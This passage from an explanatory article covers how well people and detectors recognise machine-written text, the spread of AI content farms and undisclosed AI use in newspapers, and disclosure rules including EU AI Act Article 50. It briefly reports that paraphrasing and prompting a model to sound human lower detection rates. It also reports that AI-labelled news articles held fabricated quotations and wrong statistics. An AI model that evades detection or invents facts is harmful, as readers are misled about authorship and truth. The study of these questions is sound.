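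Rewording weakens statistical detectors too, because it can replace predictable words with less predictable ones. In tests by Russell and colleagues, the statistical detector Fast-DetectGPT caught every ordinary GPT-4o article but only 57% of the paraphrased ones. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero still caught all the paraphrased articles. Every detector did worse on the o1-pro articles written with instructions to sound human. Pangram's standard version caught 90% of them, GPTZero 47% and Fast-DetectGPT 23%.

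Text that a person wrote and a model then rewrote is even harder to recognise. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts but labelled 26.5% to 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field. Some of these misses are a matter of definition, since people disagree about how much rewriting makes a text machine-written.

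By late 2026, general-purpose language models could match the specialized detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a text and asked who had written it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram, a specialized detector. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. GPT-4o, from 2024, was only 55% accurate on a smaller sample.

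### What an accusation is worth when machine-written text is rare

These rates don't tell anyone how far to trust a single accusation, because that also depends on how common machine-written text is. Let $b$ be the share of posts that are machine-written, $d$ the share of those that a detector or reader catches, and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged posts that are truly machine-written is

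$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

OpenAI's withdrawn detector identified 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. On a site with 50 machine-written posts and 950 human-written ones, it would flag 13 of the machine-written posts and about 86 of the human-written ones. Only 13% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

The result varies greatly depending on who or what is judging the text. The table applies the same calculation to the readers Russell and colleagues tested and to GPTZero's worst results on blogs in Jabarian and Imas's tests.

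| Who judges the 1,000 posts | Detection rate | False positive rate | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who don't use language models for writing | 56.7% | 52.5% | 28 | 499 | 5% |
| OpenAI's 2023 detector | 26% | 9% | 13 | 86 | 13% |
| Readers who often use them for writing | 92.7% | 3.3% | 46 | 31 | 60% |
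| GPTZero in 2025, worst blog results | 95.5% | 0.5% | 48 | 5 | 91% |

An accusation from an inexperienced reader is almost worthless here, since 5% of the posts were machine-written to begin with.

Hacker News users voted down the correct guesses that GPT-3 had written a post about overthinking, but their doubt was reasonable. Only selected users had access to GPT-3 in July 2020, so the share of posts that were machine-written was well below 5%. If it was one in a thousand, an accusation from one of the experienced readers would be right about 3% of the time, and one from an inexperienced reader about 0.1% of the time.

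But voters could also read the post themselves, and more than one person had raised the suspicion. Each accusation by an experienced reader multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the post by $d/f$, or about 28, so three independent accusations would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 96%. That calculation gives the commenters too much credit, because they could read each other's comments and nobody had measured their skill. Dozens of other people had also discussed the post without suggesting that a machine wrote it.

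Doubting a guess is not a good reason to downvote it. A wrong guess about an anonymous blog does little harm beyond being rude, but downvoting a correct one makes it less likely that anyone will check. The downvotes are easier to defend as a response to rudeness, which is how Dickson explained them, than as a judgment about who wrote the post.

### Readers who don't know there is a test

Participants in the reading experiments knew to look for machine-written text, whereas Porr's readers had no warning. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, came closer to the situation of Porr's readers by asking 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and give their impression of the sender. People who learned that AI had generated the email thought less of the sender. Those told nothing about AI showed no sign of suspicion. Their impression was almost the same as that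 of people who knew a person had written the email, even though 46% of all participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The emails were hypothetical, and Zhu and Molnar asked about the sender, not about who or what had written the email, but the result suggests that many readers don't consider AI unless prompted.

Some readers raise the possibility of AI authorship unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. In the generative AI category, the figure was 35% (13 of 37 reviews). The subject may have put the idea in readers' minds, or more of those books may really have been machine-written. Dibia could not tell which, because the books' true authorship was unknown. To measure how often unwarned readers notice machine-written text, researchers would have to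 publish comparable human and machine-written posts on a real forum and count the suspicions each kind attracted.

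## Machine-written text on websites and in newspapers, and the rules on disclosure

When Porr revealed his experiment, he predicted that GPT-3 would make online text cheaper to produce. He told MIT Technology Review that a flood of mediocre blog posts might follow, because almost anyone could now publish one, and that the value of online content would fall a lot. In his confession he also saw an opportunity for a new kind of media company, with a small team of writers who were experts at using GPT-3.

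### The BuzzFeed sum

Porr used BuzzFeed to estimate what such a company might save. BuzzFeed had 1,700 employees. He guessed that 400 of them were writers and that GPT-3 could help half of those. He assumed it would raise their output by 50%, although he put his own speedup on self-help posts at more than fivefold. The number of writers BuzzFeed would need to match the output of 200 is then

$$\frac{200}{1.5} \approx 133$$

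BuzzFeed could then do without the remaining 67 writers. At an average salary of $42,000, that would save about $2.8 million a year, which Porr rounded to $3 million.

The calculation leaves out the price of GPT-3, and most of its inputs are guesses. It also assumes that BuzzFeed's revenue depends only on how many articles it publishes. A reader objected to this assumption in a comment on the post. If a media company could produce five times as much for the same money, the reader wrote, five times as many pages would compete for people who already had too much to read, and advertising rates were low to begin with. The reader also saw no reason to pay for writing that had taken a person five minutes.

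Even if BuzzFeed's output stayed constant, as Porr assumed, its competitors could use the same software to publish more, and each BuzzFeed article would then probably earn less. If the 200 writers' articles brought in $20 million a year, a 14% fall in revenue per article would cancel the whole saving. Porr's own forecast of a flood is a good reason to expect such a fall, so his two predictions are hard to reconcile.

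### Content farms

A content farm is a site that publishes large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising money from search and social media traffic. Content farms existed before language models. Around 2010, companies such as Demand Media paid freelancers small fees for articles on popular search terms, while other sites copied articles and used software to swap in synonyms. Some of today's machine-written farms have probably replaced sites like these, so counting them all would overstate how much junk language models have added.

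The best-known count of machine-written sites comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* reports that, for the first count, NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, then used text-classification software to check the sites they found. In April 2023 they identified 49 sites, in seven languages, that were mostly or entirely machine-written.

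NewsGuard (2026) counted 3,006 sites that met its criteria in March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. A site must have a substantial amount of machine-written content, fail to disclose this clearly, and look to an average reader like the work of human journalists. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, adds a fourth criterion, strong evidence that nobody exercises significant oversight, such as an article that still contains a chatbot's error message.

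The sixtyfold increase between the two counts may partly reflect better detection. NewsGuard now screens sites with Pangram's detector before its analysts review them, which can catch farms that the phrase searches of 2023 would have missed. NewsGuard also reported growth of 300 to 500 sites a month. This must be a recent rate, because even 300 a month would have added 3,600 sites in a year, more than the total. The acceleration could reflect more farms, a better detector or both. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells this data to advertisers.

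Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported on a much higher count of more than 15,000 machine-written news sites in French alone. That is five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages, which suggests that the two counts used very different methods or definitions. Neither count measures how many people read the sites.

Most, but not all, of the farms seem to exist to earn advertising money. NewsGuard linked 358 of the sites it tracks, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The advertising sites can spread falsehoods too. One called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The story carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands.

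Brown Brothers Media resembled the company Porr had imagined more closely than an anonymous content farm did. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* that it bought established online publications on subjects such as space travel and parenting, and filled them with many thousands of machine-written articles a month. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders can't easily check.

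Porr expected the advantage to go to writers who were good at using the model. Brown Brothers also paid for publications that already had a name and an audience, which suggests that cheap text was not enough to attract readers. That fits the objection posted beneath Porr's post better than his calculation. The business was also fragile. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that, less than two weeks after the first report, the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

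### News sites and newspapers

Porr thought publishers of factual reporting were probably safe, because GPT-3 was bad at logic and facts. But in November 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing financial explainers drafted by an AI tool, under the byline "CNET Money Staff". CNET did not announce this, and readers could learn of it only by opening a description attached to the byline. After Futurism drew attention to the articles in January 2023, CNET reviewed all 77 and corrected 41. One error was the claim that $10,000 in an account paying 3% a year would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. CNET had assured readers that editors checked the articles, so either the checking was superficial or the editors trusted fluent text too much.

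*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) provides much broader evidence, covering 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Three of the researchers had also run the tests of experienced readers, and others work for Pangram, whose detector the study used. The detector labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others machine-written.

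| Articles published June–September 2025 | Share labelled AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All newspapers in the sample | 9.1% |
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| News in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal | 0.71% |
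| Opinion pieces in the same three papers | 4.56% |

False positives can explain little of the overall figure. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new or not yet released, so its false positive rate on such text is about 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 articles, but it flagged 17,059. The figure of 0.71% for news in the three national papers is less certain, since false positives could account for about a seventh of it.

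In the national papers, the gap in AI use between opinion and news comes mainly from outside contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists who wrote guest pieces used AI most, while veteran columnists hardly used it. The share of opinion pieces flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. About 86% of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI text, and the detector cannot show whether the model drafted an argument or polished a few paragraphs.

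Russell and colleagues checked by hand 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only 7 disclosed it. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing AI use, two had one banning it, and the other 186 had no public policy on it. The Guardian's 2020 op-ed, which carried an explanatory note, was more open about its use of AI than nearly all of these articles.

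Porr's doubts about factual writing were more accurate about quality than about what publishers would do. Russell and colleagues reviewed 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found invented or incorrect claims, such as fabricated quotations and wrong statistics, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because newspapers with few staff may both use it more and check less.

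*Echoes of Automation*, an earlier study by Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), found a similar pattern with different detectors. It examined more than 40,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted one as machine-written only if at least two of three detectors agreed. After ChatGPT's release, the share of opinion pieces that were fully machine-written rose about tenfold at local outlets, almost ninefold at college papers, and much less at major outlets. The starting shares were very small and probably included some false positives, so these multiples make such pieces seem more common than they were.

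### Reddit

Machine-written text has not spread equally across the internet. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared communities where people ask for practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants. They ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25. If people were pasting chatbot answers into advice threads, comments there should have become more machine-like than comments in the hobby communities.

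They found no such rise. The share of machine-written posts grew 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, but there was no extra growth in machine-written comments.

Ibrahim and Zaki's result cannot establish what share of Reddit is machine-written. They subtracted the change in hobby communities from the change in advice communities, which cancels out any constant bias in the detectors but also any increase in machine-written text that affected both groups equally. Their detectors also had trouble with short replies. Neither detector could reliably recognise comments from DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2, two of the four models they tried.

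Still, the comments are a counterexample to the idea that machine-written text will appear everywhere it can be posted once it is easy to produce. Incentives may partly explain the contrast with content farms, which earn money from each visit, while most people who answer a stranger's tax question earn nothing.

### Rules made by companies and publishers

OpenAI's early terms for GPT-3 prohibited customers from mass-producing posts for search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of making pages rank higher in search results, and from misleading readers about authorship. By 2022 OpenAI's publication policy required writers to disclose the model's role clearly and explain who had done the drafting and editing. They could not present the text as wholly the work of an AI or wholly the work of a human. Porr's blog would have broken this policy by presenting its posts as human work, and the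 Guardian's headline by crediting the whole column to an AI, though the note beneath the column disclosed much of the required information.

Google instead based its rules on purpose. In February 2023 it told site owners that it would reward useful, original pages however they were made, but would treat automation as spam if its main purpose was to manipulate search rankings. It recommended disclosing the use of AI where readers might reasonably wonder how a page was made, but did not make disclosure a condition of ranking. In March 2024 it added a policy against "scaled content abuse", which covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The policy applies both to machine-written pages and to the copied and reworded articles of older content farms. Porr's blog would probably have complied with these rules, since it published one short post a day and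 got its burst of traffic from a forum.

The Guardian published principles for generative AI in June 2023. Its journalists may include significant machine-generated elements only if there is a specific benefit, human oversight and explicit permission from a senior editor, and the newspaper promises to be open with readers when they do. The 2020 op-ed would probably have met these conditions, since a senior editor commissioned it and the newspaper disclosed the process.

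Hacker News now asks users not to post generated or AI-edited comments because the site is for conversation between humans. The rule would cover a machine-written reply in the discussion under Porr's post, but it would not by itself have kept out the post, which was a link to an outside blog.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further by requiring some disclosure by law. Two requirements in Article 50 of its AI Act apply to text, and both were in force by December 2026.

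Companies that provide AI systems must mark what their systems generate in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that new systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, while those already on the market had until 2 December. Minor grammatical corrections by a model don't require a mark, but summaries and substantial rewriting do. Readers will not normally see these marks, so the marks help search engines and platforms more than someone reading a blog.

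The other duty falls on whoever uses the system to publish. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that since 2 August publishers have had to disclose when text on matters of public interest is machine-generated or manipulated. The European Commission says the duty covers publications "without human review or editorial control".

The European Commission (2026) defined these terms in guidelines from July 2026. A text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read it. It informs the public if its purpose is to convey knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety, and scientific or cultural developments that people might debate. An article on a lifestyle site comparing how diets affect a disease would count, but a fantasy novel would not.

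A publisher can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must cover the substance and include fact-checking, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* adds that whoever holds editorial responsibility must be publicly identifiable.

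The Act's disclosure duty began six years after Porr's projects and doesn't apply to them, but it might cover the same conduct today. A blog with 26,000 visitors is clearly published, and self-help advice conveys opinions. Overthinking is probably not a matter of public interest, though exercise comes closer if a post about it makes health claims. The Act also exempts people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, which might include a student's unpaid experiment.

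If the duty did apply, Porr would have had to label the posts. He could not have relied on the exception, because he made only occasional small corrections, which fell well short of a substantive review, and he published under a false name. But Article 50 probably would not have applied to the famous post.

The op-ed falls more clearly within the rule, because the Guardian is a professional publisher and whether people should fear AI is a matter of public debate. But the Guardian's editors reshaped the material and could have rejected it, and the newspaper is publicly responsible for what it prints. If the editors also checked the facts, the op-ed would not have needed a label. It is unclear from accounts of the editing whether they did.

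Article 50 would also do little to prevent the headline "A robot wrote this entire article." It requires disclosure that a machine generated or altered a text, which the headline provides, but not disclosure of what people contributed, so exaggerating the machine's share would not breach it.

The exception would matter even more for ordinary newspapers. If the articles that Russell and colleagues flagged had appeared under these rules, publishers could have omitted labels wherever an editor had properly reviewed the text. The errors in 41 of the 100 AI-generated articles suggest that many had received no such review. A regulator would have to examine the newsroom's procedures to find out whether an article had been properly reviewed, because the published text doesn't show this.

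### When readers want to be told

Readers' views on when writers should disclose AI use don't necessarily match the law. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people short descriptions of hypothetical situations and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI. Some participants answered as readers and others as writers. The situations varied in the purpose of the text and in how the writer had used the model.

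Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. People also considered it more necessary when the writer could not have produced the AI's contribution alone, and when much of the AI's text went directly into the final version. How much effort the writer put in made no significant difference. Whether the text was meant to entertain, to teach or to help someone evaluate the writer made little difference overall.

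Readers and writers disagreed most about disclosure when the writer let the model take the lead, which made readers more likely to want disclosure but writers less likely to think it necessary. Voluntary disclosure may therefore fail in the cases that concern readers most. Writers also have a practical reason not to disclose AI use, since participants in Zhu and Molnar's experiment thought less of a sender once they learned that AI had generated the email.

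By these standards, Porr should have disclosed that GPT-3 wrote his blog, because he let the model take the lead and published its text almost unchanged. The light subject would not have excused him, since Fang and colleagues found no general exemption for entertainment, which in their study included casual blog posts. The op-ed is a less clear case because editors steered and rearranged the text, but most of its wording still came directly from the model. These standards are based on judgments about imagined situations, however, and people may care less about disclosure when they enjoy a real post.
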